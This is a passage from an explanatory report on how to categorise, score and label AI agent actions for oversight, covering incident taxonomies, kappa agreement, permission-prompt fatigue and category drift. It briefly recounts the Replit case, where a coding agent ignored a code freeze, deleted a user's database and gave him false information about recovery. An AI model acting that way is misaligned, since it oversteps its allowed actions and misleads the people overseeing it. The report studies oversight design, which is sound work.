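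| MIT, by effect | Lack of capability or robustness, or AI pursuing its own goals | Depends on why the agent ignored the freeze |
| MLCommons hazards | None | The harm wasn't in the text |
| OWASP | Rogue agents | OWASP's own example |
| EU AI Act | Probably not a serious incident | No injury, and Lemkin recovered the data |
| SB 53 | Not a critical safety incident | No injury, and far below $1 billion |
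| RAISE Act, 2025 text | Possibly a safety incident | Nobody requested the deletion, but evidence of a higher risk of critical harm is thin |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Not a critical safety incident | Same as SB 53 |

OWASP's choice is debatable. Sotiropoulos and colleagues use the Replit case as an example of a rogue agent and the compromise of Amazon Q, another coding assistant, as an example of tool misuse. They describe tool misuse as bending legitimate tools into destructive outputs, which fairly describes what Replit's agent did with its database tool. The difference is that an attacker was behind the Amazon case. A list of harms would put destroyed data in one category whether or not there was an attacker.

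Whether the deletion meets the EU definition depends on when somebody assesses it, even though the action itself stays the same. While Lemkin believed that the data was gone, a lawyer could have argued that its loss was serious harm to property, or that losing records about people breached data-protection duties. Both arguments became much weaker once he had restored the database.

SB 53's clause on deception doesn't seem to cover the false information the agent gave Lemkin. He was a user, not the model's developer, and a wrong answer about restoring a database isn't necessarily an attempt to get around controls. The 2025 text of the RAISE Act comes closest, because its words about behaviour that no user requested describe the event almost exactly. But the event doesn't meet the rest of the test unless somebody can show that a deleted business database is evidence of a higher risk of mass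 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

The event also shows a problem with the office company's category of "destructive" actions. The deletion doesn't qualify because Lemkin could undo it without help, although he didn't know that at the time. The company should therefore count an action as reversible only if somebody has confirmed before the call that it can be undone.

Since the schemes disagree so much, the log should store the four facets of the action and also what the agent removed, whom it concerned, whether anybody was hurt, what it cost, how long the loss lasted, and what instructions the agent had. The company can then apply each definition again if the facts change.

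### Why one severity score isn't enough

Severity scales usually combine how much a harm affects (its extent), how long it lasts and who suffers it. Suppose the company scores each of these from 1 to 5 and takes the average:

| Event | Extent | Duration | Who suffers it | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A deleted customer database, restored the next day | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| A patient's day without insulin | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

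Both events get a 2, but the second calls for a doctor. An average can also hide disagreement between reviewers. A second reviewer might score the database 1 for extent, because it belonged to one customer, and 4 for duration, because the customer will spend weeks checking the restored records. The average is still 2, so the reviewers appear to agree although they see the event quite differently.

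Using the highest score avoids some of this. Galdon Clavell and colleagues grade a published test of whether GPT-4-0314, an old model, would reveal e-mail addresses in its context. It revealed none when simply asked, 51% after seeing one example of a model revealing such data, and 84% after three. On their 0-to-5 scale, these results have severities of 1, 4 and 5. The highest severity determines the overall grade, which is E, the worst. The average rate, 45%, would hide the most useful finding, that the model protected the addresses until somebody made a small effort to get them.

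If the highest score sets the grade, one bad result out of twenty gives the same grade as twenty out of twenty. Eticas therefore adds a note on whether the problem is isolated or systemic.

The thresholds contain judgements as well. Severity 5 starts at 60% for data that a user typed in, but at 30% for data that the model memorised in training. Galdon Clavell and colleagues reason that users have some awareness of what they typed in, but none of what the model memorised. A rate of 40% therefore scores 5 for memorised data and less than 5 for typed-in data. This choice is defensible, but anyone who sees only the score will not know about it. Eticas also describes the thresholds as a first attempt and expects to refine them.

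Some scales that appear to measure severity actually measure frequency. MLCommons grades a chatbot "Poor" if it gives more than three times as many unacceptable answers as a reference system, and "Excellent" if fewer than 0.1% of its answers are unacceptable. An answer that helps somebody build a weapon counts the same as one that gives financial advice without a disclaimer. MLCommons also publishes a grade for each hazard, which a buyer should look at before the overall grade.

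Legal thresholds are another reason to keep the parts of a score. SB 53 requires a count of deaths and serious injuries or a sum of money, and a score of 4 alone doesn't give either.

### One shared list or several with a crosswalk

The main argument for a single shared list is that people now misunderstand each other. Slattery and colleagues point out that "privacy" can mean either that a model doesn't leak its training data or that people are free from government surveillance. They also found that the average framework covers only 8 of their 24 subdomains, so two companies that use different lists will probably overlook different risks. With one list, a regulator could add up incidents from many companies without converting between categories.

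Galdon Clavell and colleagues argue for several lists because different jobs need risks divided in different ways. Auditors want to know what can go wrong, while developers want risks sorted by stage of development. Others divide risks by source or by ethical principle. Eticas has a commercial interest in this argument, since it sells audits based on its own list, and it publishes only 32 of that list's 70 subcategories. But the law settles much of the question, because a company subject to both EU and California law has to work with two definitions regardless of what it does about the rest.

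Using several lists together requires a crosswalk, a table showing which categories correspond. Eticas maps its list to 18 others. With that list as a hub, 18 crosswalks are enough, whereas linking every pair of the 19 lists would take 171. Eticas labels each link as an exact, close, broad, narrow or related match. Its subcategory for worse outcomes among protected groups has ten matches in eight frameworks, but none are exact; nine are close and one is broad.

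Readers may be tempted to follow two links in a row through the hub, which can lead to serious errors. One of the nine close matches is MIT's subdomain for unfair discrimination. Another is a control in ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard, under which organisations carry out an impact assessment. Anyone who follows the links from MIT's list through Eticas's to the ISO standard will conclude that discrimination is much the same thing as assessing it. Because a harm and an activity are different kinds of thing, Galdon Clavell and colleagues don't call the ISO match exact, but even "close" overstates the similarity.

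Crosswalks can also have gaps and errors. NIST's list of twelve risks from generative AI includes intellectual property, for which Eticas has no category. The crosswalk rightly records a gap instead of a weak match, so a user can look elsewhere for help with copyright. But Eticas maintains the links by hand, and people make mistakes. For example, Galdon Clavell and colleagues include "insufficient observability" among OWASP's ten categories, but it isn't one of them.

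A shared list wouldn't remove the need for such care. Akka's software documentation, *Hazard reference*, tags rules and test cases with hazards from two taxonomies, mainly version 1.1 of the MLCommons list. Akka's summary of non-violent crimes includes defamation, which has its own category in version 1.0 of the MLCommons list. Its summary of violent crimes mentions harm to people, while the MLCommons definition also covers animals. Two companies could use the same identifier and still count different events if one works from Akka's summary and the other from the MLCommons definition.

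Several lists with a crosswalk seem better than one list for every purpose. Each link in the crosswalk should give the version of both lists and the kind of match, and users should follow only one link at a time. The crosswalk is then good enough for comparing trends or finding gaps. But a lawyer deciding whether to report a deleted database should go back to the facts and the statute, because a close match between two categories doesn't create or remove a legal duty.

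## Testing whether people and models apply the categories alike

Definitions and crosswalks are of little use if two people read the same definition and label the same call differently, so the first test of a category is whether labellers agree. This test is fairly easy to run, since it takes two labellers and a sample of calls, and nobody has to know the right answers in advance. The reversibility registry hasn't been tested this way, because only one person reviewed its labels.

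Reviewers can agree on how to apply a category and still be wrong. Two reviewers who both believe that the recycle bin keeps deleted folders will agree that the worker can undo a deletion, but both will be mistaken if the provider has changed the tool so that it no longer keeps them. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) found a similar shared mistake among 196 people who rate the severity of software vulnerabilities. When asked what a measure called "availability" covers, 74 chose the official guide's definition, which is limited to the performance and operation of the affected component. But 112 chose the same wrong answer, which also included the component's data.

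### Correcting agreement for chance

Suppose the company's office manager and IT manager each label the same 100 calls:

| | IT manager: destructive | IT manager: not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office manager: destructive | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Office manager: not | 5 | 80 | 85 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

They agree on 90 calls, so the observed agreement is 0.90. Some of this agreement would happen even if neither looked at the calls. If each labeled a random 15% of calls "destructive", they would both say "destructive" with probability 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225 and both say "not" with probability 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.745.

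Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the labellers have filled:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) = 0.155 / 0.255, or about 0.61. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Kappa depends heavily on how common the category is. In each of these cases the managers disagree about ten calls, five each way:

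| Both "destructive" | Both "not" | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 45 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 80 | 0.90 | 0.745 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 89 | 0.90 | 0.887 | 0.11 |

When almost every call is harmless, two labellers can agree most of the time just by saying "not destructive". If each independently marked a random 0.8% of calls as irreversible, the rate in Anthropic's sample, they would agree on 98.4% of calls with a kappa of 0.

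Some statisticians consider this sensitivity a flaw and prefer measures that estimate chance agreement differently, such as Gwet's AC. For oversight rules, though, the low kappa in the last row is a fair warning. The rule exists for destructive calls, and the managers agreed on only one of the 11 calls that at least one of them labelled destructive.

Cohen's kappa compares two labellers. Fleiss' kappa handles any fixed number of labels per call, and different people may label different calls. It scores each call by the share of pairs of labellers who agree. If two of three reviewers say "destructive" and the third doesn't, one of the three pairs agrees, so the call scores 1/3. Suppose three reviewers are unanimous on 88 of 100 calls and split two to one on the other 12. The average score is (88 + 12 × 1/3) / 100 = 0.92. If 14% of all their labels are "destructive", chance agreement is 0.14²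 + 0.86² = 0.759, and kappa is about 0.67. A single kappa for the whole group can hide one reviewer who disagrees with everyone else, so it helps to check agreement between each pair of reviewers too.

There is no agreed threshold for a good kappa. Stein calls 0.3 "fair", whereas Wunder and colleagues call anything from 0.21 to 0.40 "poor", though for a different coefficient. Kappa estimates are also uncertain in small samples. With 100 calls, the managers' kappa of 0.61 has a margin of error of roughly plus or minus 0.23.

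### What fourteen validators made of agent tools

Stein's study is the largest test so far of categories for agent tools. Stein narrowed 73,338 candidate servers from GitHub and a directory called Smithery to 19,388 servers offering 177,436 tools. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled each tool by whether it perceives, reasons or acts (the purposes in NIST's taxonomy) and by which of 12 domains of work it supports. It also labelled each server by whether it gives access to a narrow environment, such as one company's software, or a general one, such as the open web.

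Fourteen people with master's or doctoral degrees in machine learning then checked samples. According to the appendix, eight labelled tools and six labelled servers, 100 each. They chose a category without seeing the model's choice. In an earlier study that Stein cites, the checkers judged whether the model's label was acceptable, a much easier test to pass.

| Facet | Items | Agreement with the model | Model's largest category | Fleiss' kappa |
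|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception, reasoning or action | Tools | 81% | 51% | 0.7 |
| Domain of work | Tools | 74% | 67% | 0.57 |
| Domain of work | Servers | 78% | 68% | 0.32 |
| Narrow or general purpose | Servers | 72% | 79% | 0.3 |

The percentages compare people with the model, but the kappas probably compare people with each other. The main text calls the 0.32 "human-human", and a caption describes kappa as measured across the validators. The appendix is less clear, because it gives each kappa in brackets after the agreement with the model. The arithmetic supports the main text, because 0.32 isn't the 78% corrected for chance. 78% agreement would give a kappa of 0.32 only if chance agreement were about 68%, and the model's distribution of servers over the domains implies about 49%. If the 0.32 describes the people, any two of them agreed on about 65% of the servers, less often than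 they agreed with the model.

The fourth column gives a baseline for the third. It shows how often someone would match the model by always choosing its most common category, assuming that the samples resembled the whole collection. The validators did far better than this baseline when choosing between perception, reasoning and action, but worse when choosing between narrow and general purpose. Labelling every server "narrow" would have matched the model on about 79% of them, compared with the validators' 72%.

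Stein's finding that the share of action tools has grown therefore depends on the most reliable facet in the study, while the finding that general-purpose tools rose from 41% to 50% of downloads depends on the least reliable. The second finding could still be right, since a few popular servers account for many of the downloads and a web browser is easy to recognise as general. But a company would be unwise to write a rule about "general-purpose tools" without defining the term more precisely than the study does.

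### Why some facets are easier to apply

The easiest facet to label covers something that tool descriptions usually state. A labeller can often tell from the verb that `read_file` perceives and `edit_file` acts. There is no similar sign that a tool is "general purpose". The model's instructions gave generic access to files as an example of a general environment and a pre-configured service as an example of a narrow one, but a server that can reach every file in one company's shared drive partly fits both. Generality is a continuum, and people draw the line at different points on it.

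The domain of work is also hard to label because many tools serve several domains. Stein lists a spreadsheet server under business and finance, but a scientist or a teacher could use it just as well. Labelling whole servers makes this worse because one server can bundle different kinds of tools. The validators' kappa for domain was 0.57 on tools and 0.32 on servers. For perception, reasoning or action, it was 0.7 on tools and 0.5 on servers, even though the labelling rule gave a mixed server the highest level of any of its tools. The comparison is loose because different people labelled the tools and the servers, but it is a reason to label the smallest unit that a rule can act on.

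Facets that depend on what someone wants seem harder still, which fits the trouble Claude Code's classifier had with consent. In one of Anthropic's examples, the classifier treated a user's approval of an earlier action as approval for a similar new one. "Risky" has the same problem. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) describes it as a subjective judgement that depends on context and on how much risk a person tolerates. People with different tolerances will disagree about whether a call is risky even when they understand it well, so it is better to have them label what the call does and set the tolerance in the rule.

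### Security analysts and the coin toss

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) has been in use much longer than any scheme for agents. It is in effect a faceted classification. An analyst picks a value for each of eight metrics, such as whether an attacker needs the victim to do something, and a formula turns the values into a severity score from 0 to 10. Companies use the score to decide which vulnerabilities to fix first.

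Wunder and colleagues gave each of their 196 participants four descriptions from a set of eight. All the participants used CVSS at work, for 6.5 years on average. The researchers concentrated on three metrics that experts had called troublesome, and measured agreement with Finn's coefficient, on which 0 again means no better than chance:

| Metric | Case | Split | Finn's coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
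| Attack vector | Flaw in Google Chrome | 70% network, 30% local | 0.33 |
| Attack vector | Flaw in Adobe Acrobat | 60% local, 40% network | 0.21 |
| User interaction | Victim must click a malicious link | 76% required | 0.25 |
| User interaction | Victim must visit an infected page | 58% required | 0.02 |
| Scope | All five cases tested | About 60% unchanged, 40% changed | 0.04 to 0.08 |

Scope records whether a flaw in one component affects others beyond its security boundary. One participant wrote, "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses." Participants' answers split in nearly the same proportions whatever the vulnerability, which suggests that the answers depended little on the cases.

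The infected page is a different kind of failure, because the official examples give the answer, which is that visiting the page counts as interaction. Many participants evidently didn't know this. About 30% had never read the documentation, and only about a quarter used it while scoring. Those who used it scored more accurately, but years of experience made no difference. Wunder and colleagues suggest putting the guidance into the online calculator that most analysts already have open. For the company, this means putting rulings on hard cases in the labelling form or the model's instructions rather than in a manual.

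One participant chose an attack vector arbitrarily to get the low score that seemed right. Labellers of agent actions could also choose labels to get the outcome they want. For example, a reviewer who is tired of prompts about a tool can stop them by falsely recording that the user can undo its effects. The log will then contain this entry instead of the reviewer's objection to the rule.

The choice of coefficient also matters. In a case where 60% chose "network" and nearly 30% chose "adjacent network", Finn's coefficient was 0.75, although the split looks much like the one for Chrome. The coefficient treats the values as evenly spaced points on a scale, so it counts a disagreement between neighbouring values as minor. "The user alone can undo it" and "only with someone's help" are also neighbours, but in the company's scheme the difference decides whether a deletion is destructive. Finn's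 coefficient would therefore give too little weight to the disagreements that matter most.

Official scores also conflict. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, 2026) compared the scores in the US National Vulnerability Database with those from the bodies that register vulnerabilities, many of them software makers. The two scores conflicted in 26,931 (61%) of the 43,997 entries that had both.

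Some of these conflicts aren't mistakes. A distributor that ships software with an extra protection switched on may rightly score a flaw lower than the database does, because the flaw is less dangerous in its product. The two are labelling different things under one identifier. Other conflicts arise partly because the descriptions leave out information the scorers had. Microsoft had 291 groups of entries with identical descriptions, and scores differed within 207 of them (71%). When Zhang and colleagues also required the entries in each group to share a weakness type and a product, scores still differed within 75 of 159 groups (47%).

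A kappa near zero can also mean that two schemes measure different things. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) compared CVSS with three other systems for ranking vulnerabilities and found kappas between −0.01 and 0.01. The systems rate vulnerabilities from different perspectives, so these low kappas are not evidence that anyone applied them badly.

### Whether finer categories lower agreement

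People can have trouble applying very fine categories consistently, such as those in SNOMED CT, a medical vocabulary with about 300,000 codes. In *Qualitative analysis of manual annotations of clinical text with SNOMED CT* (Miñarro-Giménez, Martínez-Costa and colleagues, 2018), two medically trained people coded 20 short clinical texts with a large subset of the codes. Two experts then prepared a reference version, with the texts divided into 231 phrases. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (another chance-corrected coefficient), ranged from 0.37 to 0.64 depending on how strictly the codes had to match, below the researchers' target of at least 0.8.

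Both coders matched the reference on only 50 phrases, and neither matched it on 92. They agreed with each other on 17 of those 92, so checking agreement alone would have passed 17 labels that the experts rejected. The figure of 17 is probably a little higher because the experts had seen the coders' work and tried to improve on it even where the coders agreed.

Miñarro-Giménez and colleagues attributed 156 of 247 instances of disagreement to the coders, mostly to carelessness such as copying errors. They attributed 38 to the guidelines and 22 to the structure of SNOMED CT, and did not identify fine categories as the main cause. One coder read "MVT", an abbreviation for three cancer drugs, as a multivitamin. The researchers couldn't ask the coders what they had been thinking, so "carelessness" may include some confusion over similar codes. A vocabulary this large also gives people more chances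 to pick a similar code by accident.

Raters can agree much more on coarse results. In *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a payment protocol for agents, eight people rated threats on 21 detailed factors after two practice examples. The researchers computed a severity band from each set of ratings, and the bands matched between pairs of raters 92.3% of the time. That figure isn't corrected for chance, so it would be high anyway if most threats fell into one band. It also measures agreement only on the bands, so the raters may have disagreed about many of the factors.

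Merging two categories can never lower raw agreement, since it removes disputes between them and creates none, so using finer categories can lower it. Stein found that two different models agreed on less than 70% of work-domain assignments below the top level of 12 domains. But having few categories doesn't guarantee agreement. Agreement on scope, which has only two values, was lower than on the SNOMED CT codes. Clear boundaries seem to matter more than the number of categories, and a company should split a category only if some rule needs the distinction and labellers can see it.

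### What people understand when a rule asks them

People who answer permission prompts are labellers too, and they work under worse conditions than the volunteers in an agreement study. An early example is Android, which showed users a list of what an app would be able to do before they installed it, with the items grouped under headings such as "Phone calls". In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) surveyed 308 users online and watched another 25 choose and install apps.

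In both studies, about 17% of participants looked at the permissions. In the laboratory study, 42% didn't know the permissions list existed. Three participants said they used to read it but had stopped, which isn't surprising, since about 90% of apps showed a warning. Comprehension was worse than attention, with only 8 of 302 respondents (3%) answering all three multiple-choice questions about permissions correctly.

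The categories caused much of the confusion. The permission to place calls appeared under the heading "Services that cost you money". Asked what it allowed, 35% of respondents chose placing calls and 32% chose charging purchases to their credit card. In the laboratory, people's explanations of permissions were too broad 29% of the time, nearly always because of the category heading. Such broad readings matter because people who believe that every app can do something alarming have little reason to read the next warning.

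Participants also struggled to say what a permission didn't cover. Only 9 of the 25 could tell whether an app on their own phone could send text messages. To answer, they had to know that sending messages had its own permission, so they needed to know about permissions that weren't listed on the screen as well as those that were. Felt and colleagues recommended a shorter list that people could remember, headings that name risks instead of technical resources, and no warnings for harmless permissions. But they wanted to keep headings, because grouping eight permissions under three headings leaves less to read.

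Much of this has recurred with permission prompts for agents. The 97% approval rate among Claude Code users was up from 93% in Anthropic's earlier data. Anthropic also reports that 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created a rule that allows certain commands without asking, and that 62% had either bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. Many of the rules allow any code in a language such as Python, which in practice lets the agent run almost anything. If an oversight rule triggers too many prompts, users may create a much broader exception than the rule's author would have written.

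The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review under time pressure. The study warns against treating repeated approval as trust, since it may only reflect fatigue or a deadline. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the agent developers Anthropic and Perplexity both name approval fatigue as a core vulnerability.

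Attention doesn't help much if the approval prompt lacks the facts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports involved both). For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code is in that file. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the deciding facts may not be in the action itself.

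An agreement study is limited evidence of how people will apply the categories in daily work. Two managers with a written definition and plenty of time may reach a kappa of 0.8 on calls that they would approve without careful review at the fiftieth prompt of the day.

### A test the company can run

The company can test its facets in a few days, starting with the one that records whether the user can undo an action. A random sample alone may contain too few rare calls. If 0.8% of calls are irreversible, 100 random calls will contain about one. The company should add calls that are likely to be rare or hard to classify, such as deletions, changes to permissions and calls from new tools. It should record how it chose them, because the resulting kappa applies to that mixture and not to ordinary traffic.

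Two labellers then work through the sample with the same definitions and the same evidence about each call. They should resemble the labellers the company will use, so one may be the model. They must not see each other's answers. Zhang and colleagues found that the odds of a conflict were about eight times higher when the registering body published its score before the national database than when the database went first. One possible explanation is that some scorers follow a score they can already see.

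Suppose the office manager and the IT manager label 100 calls that change something:

| | IT manager: user alone | IT manager: with help | IT manager: not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office manager: user alone | 50 | 12 | 1 |
| Office manager: with help | 3 | 14 | 2 |
| Office manager: not at all | 1 | 2 | 15 |

In this confusion table, the managers agree on the 79 calls along the diagonal, chance agreement is 0.426, and kappa is about 0.63. The disagreements are more useful than the kappa. In 12 calls the office manager thought the user could undo the action alone and the IT manager thought the user would need help, while the reverse happened only three times. Careless slips would tend to go in both directions about equally often, so the managers are probably reading the definition differently.

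They now go through the disputed calls together. *Coding of procedures documented by general practitioners in Swedish primary care* followed the same order: two coders worked through records in batches, first independently and then jointly, and took what they couldn't settle to a panel of experts. Sorting the disputes by cause helps, because a new definition won't fix a copying error. *Mapping the categories of the Swedish primary health care version of ICD-10*, a study of matching one medical vocabulary to another, separates misunderstandings and human errors from problems in the coding systems.

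Suppose 10 of the 12 calls delete colleagues' folders. On this drive a deleted folder goes to its owner's recycle bin, which the IT manager knew and the office manager didn't. The company can change the definition to "the user can restore it from their own account without asking anybody" and add the folder's owner to the evidence shown to labellers. If it changed only the definition, the office manager would still have to guess whether the user could restore the folder.

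Merging "user alone" and "with help" into "can be undone" would make the rule unworkable, because the company defines a destructive action as one that the user alone can't undo. Of the 21 disputes, 17 are about that distinction, and the answer in each of the 17 determines whether the worker gets a prompt. The merge would raise kappa from 0.63 to about 0.80 without improving anyone's understanding of the categories.

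The retest needs new calls. In a study by Wunder and colleagues, two researchers coded 40 of the 311 participant comments, discussed their disagreements, adjusted the codebook and then coded the whole set. Kappa exceeded 0.75 for 11 of the 21 codes, and three of the others were catch-alls for unclear statements. This is a sound way to build a codebook, but the final round included the 40 comments the researchers had already discussed, which may have raised kappa slightly. The company should also bring in at least one new labeller, since the two managers now share an understanding that may not be in the written definition.

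Two further checks can find problems that measuring agreement misses. For a few calls on which everybody agrees, somebody should test on dummy data whether they can be undone. During an ordinary working day, some of the people who will answer the prompts should also explain what "destructive" covers and name something it doesn't.

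## How categories drift in everyday use

An agreement test shows how labellers apply a category on the day of the test. By the summer, the office manager and the IT manager may still agree, but both may label different calls "destructive" than they did in January. Websites where people tag things freely are a good place to start studying such changes, because they keep a dated record of every label and nobody controls the vocabulary.

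### Tags that settle

Delicious was a website where people bookmarked web pages and added whatever tags they liked. For *The Structure of Collaborative Tagging Systems*, Golder and Huberman collected two data sets from it in June 2005. One had the full history of 212 popular pages, with 19,422 bookmarks. The other had all 68,668 bookmarks of 229 randomly chosen users.

Although many people tagged as they pleased, each tag's share of all the tags on a page usually became nearly constant after the first 100 or so bookmarks. On one page this happened at least 100 days before the page became popular.

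Golder and Huberman explain the pattern with an urn model that Eggenberger and Pólya devised in 1923 to describe contagion. The urn starts with one red and one black ball. At each step somebody draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. For tagging, red might stand for the tag "cleanup" and black for "deletion", and each draw for a person who copies an earlier tag. Three runs of six draws might go like this:

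| Draws | Share of red after each draw |
|---|---|
| Red, red, black, red, red, red | 67%, 75%, 60%, 67%, 71%, 75% |
| Black, black, red, black, black, black | 33%, 25%, 40%, 33%, 29%, 25% |
| Red, black, black, red, red, black | 67%, 50%, 40%, 50%, 57%, 50% |

After six draws the urn holds eight balls, of which one to seven are red, and all seven outcomes are equally likely. The share of red balls eventually settles, because each new ball matters less than the one before. If 68 of 102 balls are red after 100 draws, the share is 66.7%. One more draw can only move it to 67.0% or 66.0%, and it will probably always stay within about nine percentage points of 66.7%. But a second urn with the same rules could just as easily settle at 20%.

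A label can be stable without being correct, and people starting over might settle on a different one. If the first few people to tag `delete_folder` happen to choose "cleanup" and later people copy them, "cleanup" can remain the most common label even though "deletion" is more accurate.

Copying may not fully explain why the shares settled. Delicious suggested popular tags to its users, but the shares of rarer tags, which it didn't suggest, settled too. Golder and Huberman think shared knowledge also played a part, since many users had a technical background. Either could produce a flat curve. If each person independently had a 70% chance of choosing "deletion", the share would also settle, but near 70% every time. Each page on Delicious had only one history, so nobody could check whether a second would have settled at the same shares.

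Later researchers tested more formally whether tag use settles. *The Role of Tag Suggestions in Folksonomies* (2009), which discusses 2007 results from Halpin and colleagues, describes two signs of settling. One is a power law, in which a few tags account for most uses and the proportions stay the same as the counts grow. The other is a low Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two distributions differ, between the tag distributions at two dates. The causes of settling were still unknown in 2009.

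Settled tags can also change. Golder and Huberman mention a page where the tag "ajax" suddenly became common after people began using the word for a set of web technologies that previously had no shared name.

### Several words for one thing

Golder and Huberman describe three problems that affect both tags and taxonomies. A word can have several related meanings, as "window" can mean the opening or the glass. Several words, such as "tv" and "television", can have the same meaning. People also choose different levels of detail, so one person may tag a page "perl" and another "programming". Agent tools have all three problems. "Archive" may mean moving a file to storage or taking it out of use, "purge" and "wipe" both mean deleting, and a database specialist may write "schema migration" where an office manager would write "change".

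Duplicates don't necessarily disappear over time. *Collaborative Tagging and Semiotic Dynamics* analyses data from Delicious and a similar site, which suggest that frequent tags with equivalent meanings can compete.

People also agree on words less than designers often assume. In 1987 Furnas, Landauer and Gomez studied the words people spontaneously chose for things in five areas where they might use a computer. In every area, the probability that two people favoured the same word was below 0.20. In simulations of many common situations, a system that recognised only its designer's favourite word failed 80% to 90% of the time. A program that looks for "delete" in tool names would have the same weakness.

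Furnas and colleagues recommend unlimited aliasing, which means accepting every word that people use for a thing. The company could keep a list that maps "purge", "wipe", "remove" and "trash" to `ACT-04`. The labeller should treat a match only as a suggestion, because an alias can have several meanings. "Clear", for example, might mean emptying a form or erasing a table.

New distinctions cause a different problem, because earlier records were labelled without them. One Delicious user first used a certain tag at around the 2,500th bookmark. If the tag marked a distinction he had only just begun to make, he would have had to go back through 2,500 bookmarks to apply it. Until he did, a search for the tag would have missed all of them. The company will have the same problem if a reviewer starts counting `sync_folders` calls as destructive in June. Unless somebody relabels the earlier calls,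 the agent will appear in the log to have begun destroying things only that month.

### Where tagging differs from oversight

On Delicious, a page that 70% of people tag "deletion" and 30% tag "cleanup" is easy to find under either word, but an oversight rule needs a single label for each call. If labellers mark the same kind of action as destructive only 70% of the time, the other 30% of those calls run without a prompt, even if the proportions stay steady. The tags on a Delicious page also took about a hundred taggings to settle, and most calls get only one label.

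A fixed vocabulary partly solves this problem because labellers can't invent a second name for a category. They can still interpret its definition differently, or choose a broad category where others choose a narrow one.

The comparison holds best for copying. If the labelling form shows how people labelled similar calls before, it can work like the urn, and an early mistake may become standard practice. *Case as Judge* (2026) describes a content moderation system that relies on past cases but guards against this. Twenty senior moderators labelled the first cases over five rounds. New cases go into a separate log, which the system doesn't use to make decisions, and people check samples of that log against the current policy. The company could likewise show labellers only past cases that someone has reviewed.

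### Changes in label, definition and membership

*Concept drift and how to identify it* uses the European Union to show how the parts of a concept can change separately. The label changed from "European Community" to "European Union", and the definition changed as an economic community took on political and security policies. The membership grew from six countries to 27. Each country joined by a deliberate decision, so similar growth in an oversight vocabulary wouldn't count as drift.

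If the company gives `ACT-04` a new label, programs that look up the identifier are unaffected, though people may read the rule differently. A new definition has no effect until a labeller applies it. Changing which actions belong to the category immediately changes what the rule does.

The paper proposes measuring a concept's stability by comparing its membership at two dates. Individual calls are always new, so the company should compare kinds of call instead. Suppose calls from ten tools fell under "destructive" in January and calls from eight did in December, with six tools on both lists. The two lists contain twelve different tools, so the overlap is 6/12, or 50%. The company should then find out whether it replaced its tools or its reviewers changed their habits.

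A more serious change, which the paper calls a shift, happens when a concept's old members resemble another concept more than they resemble its own later version. The six founding members of the EU are closer to the paper's category of "Central European states" than to today's list of EU countries. Similarly, if reviewers gradually come to ignore everything that goes to the recycle bin, "destructive" will cover roughly what "permanent deletion" used to cover.

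The paper also allows for the view that a concept exists only at one moment and is succeeded by similar ones. On this view, a concept can split into two successors, one that keeps its label and another that keeps most of its members. For example, "destructive" might come to mean only permanent deletions, while most of the actions it once covered are relabelled "routine file management". A rule applied by label would then no longer cover most of the actions its author had in mind.

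### When harmful actions become rare

People judge a case partly by comparing it with others they have seen recently, so a category can change even if the definition, the tools and the labellers stay the same. *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated this in seven studies.

In the first study, 21 students saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colours from very purple to very blue, and decided whether each was blue. For one group, half of the dots came from the blue half of the range throughout. For the other group, that share fell from 50% in the first 200 trials to 6% from trial 351 onward. By the last 200 trials, the second group was calling dots blue that it had earlier judged not to be blue. The first group's answers hardly changed.

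Levari and colleagues then varied the conditions:

| Study | Participants | What was different | Effect on the category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39 | A warning that blue dots would become rarer | Widened |
| 3 | 91 | An instruction to be consistent, for some with a chance of a $10 bonus | Widened |
| 4 | 37 | A sudden fall for some participants | Widened |
| 5 | 22 | Blue dots became more common | Narrowed |
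| 6 | 48 | Faces, of which fewer and fewer were threatening | Widened |
| 7 | 84 | Research proposals, of which fewer and fewer were unethical | Widened |

The instruction to be consistent didn't help on its own. The bonus seems to have reduced the widening without stopping it.

Study 7 is the closest to reviewing agent actions. Participants approved or rejected 240 short proposals for experiments, including ambiguous ones such as giving people a plant as a remedy for itching when it causes itching. As clearly unethical proposals fell from a third of the total to about 4%, participants rejected more of the ambiguous ones. Reviewers at the company might also start to call ordinary overwrites destructive once the agent has stopped deleting client folders. The log would then understate how much the agent had improved.

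However, research on tasks such as searching luggage for weapons has found the opposite, with people missing more targets when targets are rare. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) suggests that feedback explains the difference. The researchers repeated the dot task online, with blue dots falling from 50% to 10%, and analysed the answers of 51 people, who each did the task once with feedback on every answer and once without. Participants widened the category "blue" without feedback and narrowed it with feedback. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice how seldom they say "blue" and compensate, while people with feedback notice that most of their mistakes are false alarms. In a second experiment, with shapes, people who had feedback in the first round didn't widen the category in the second.

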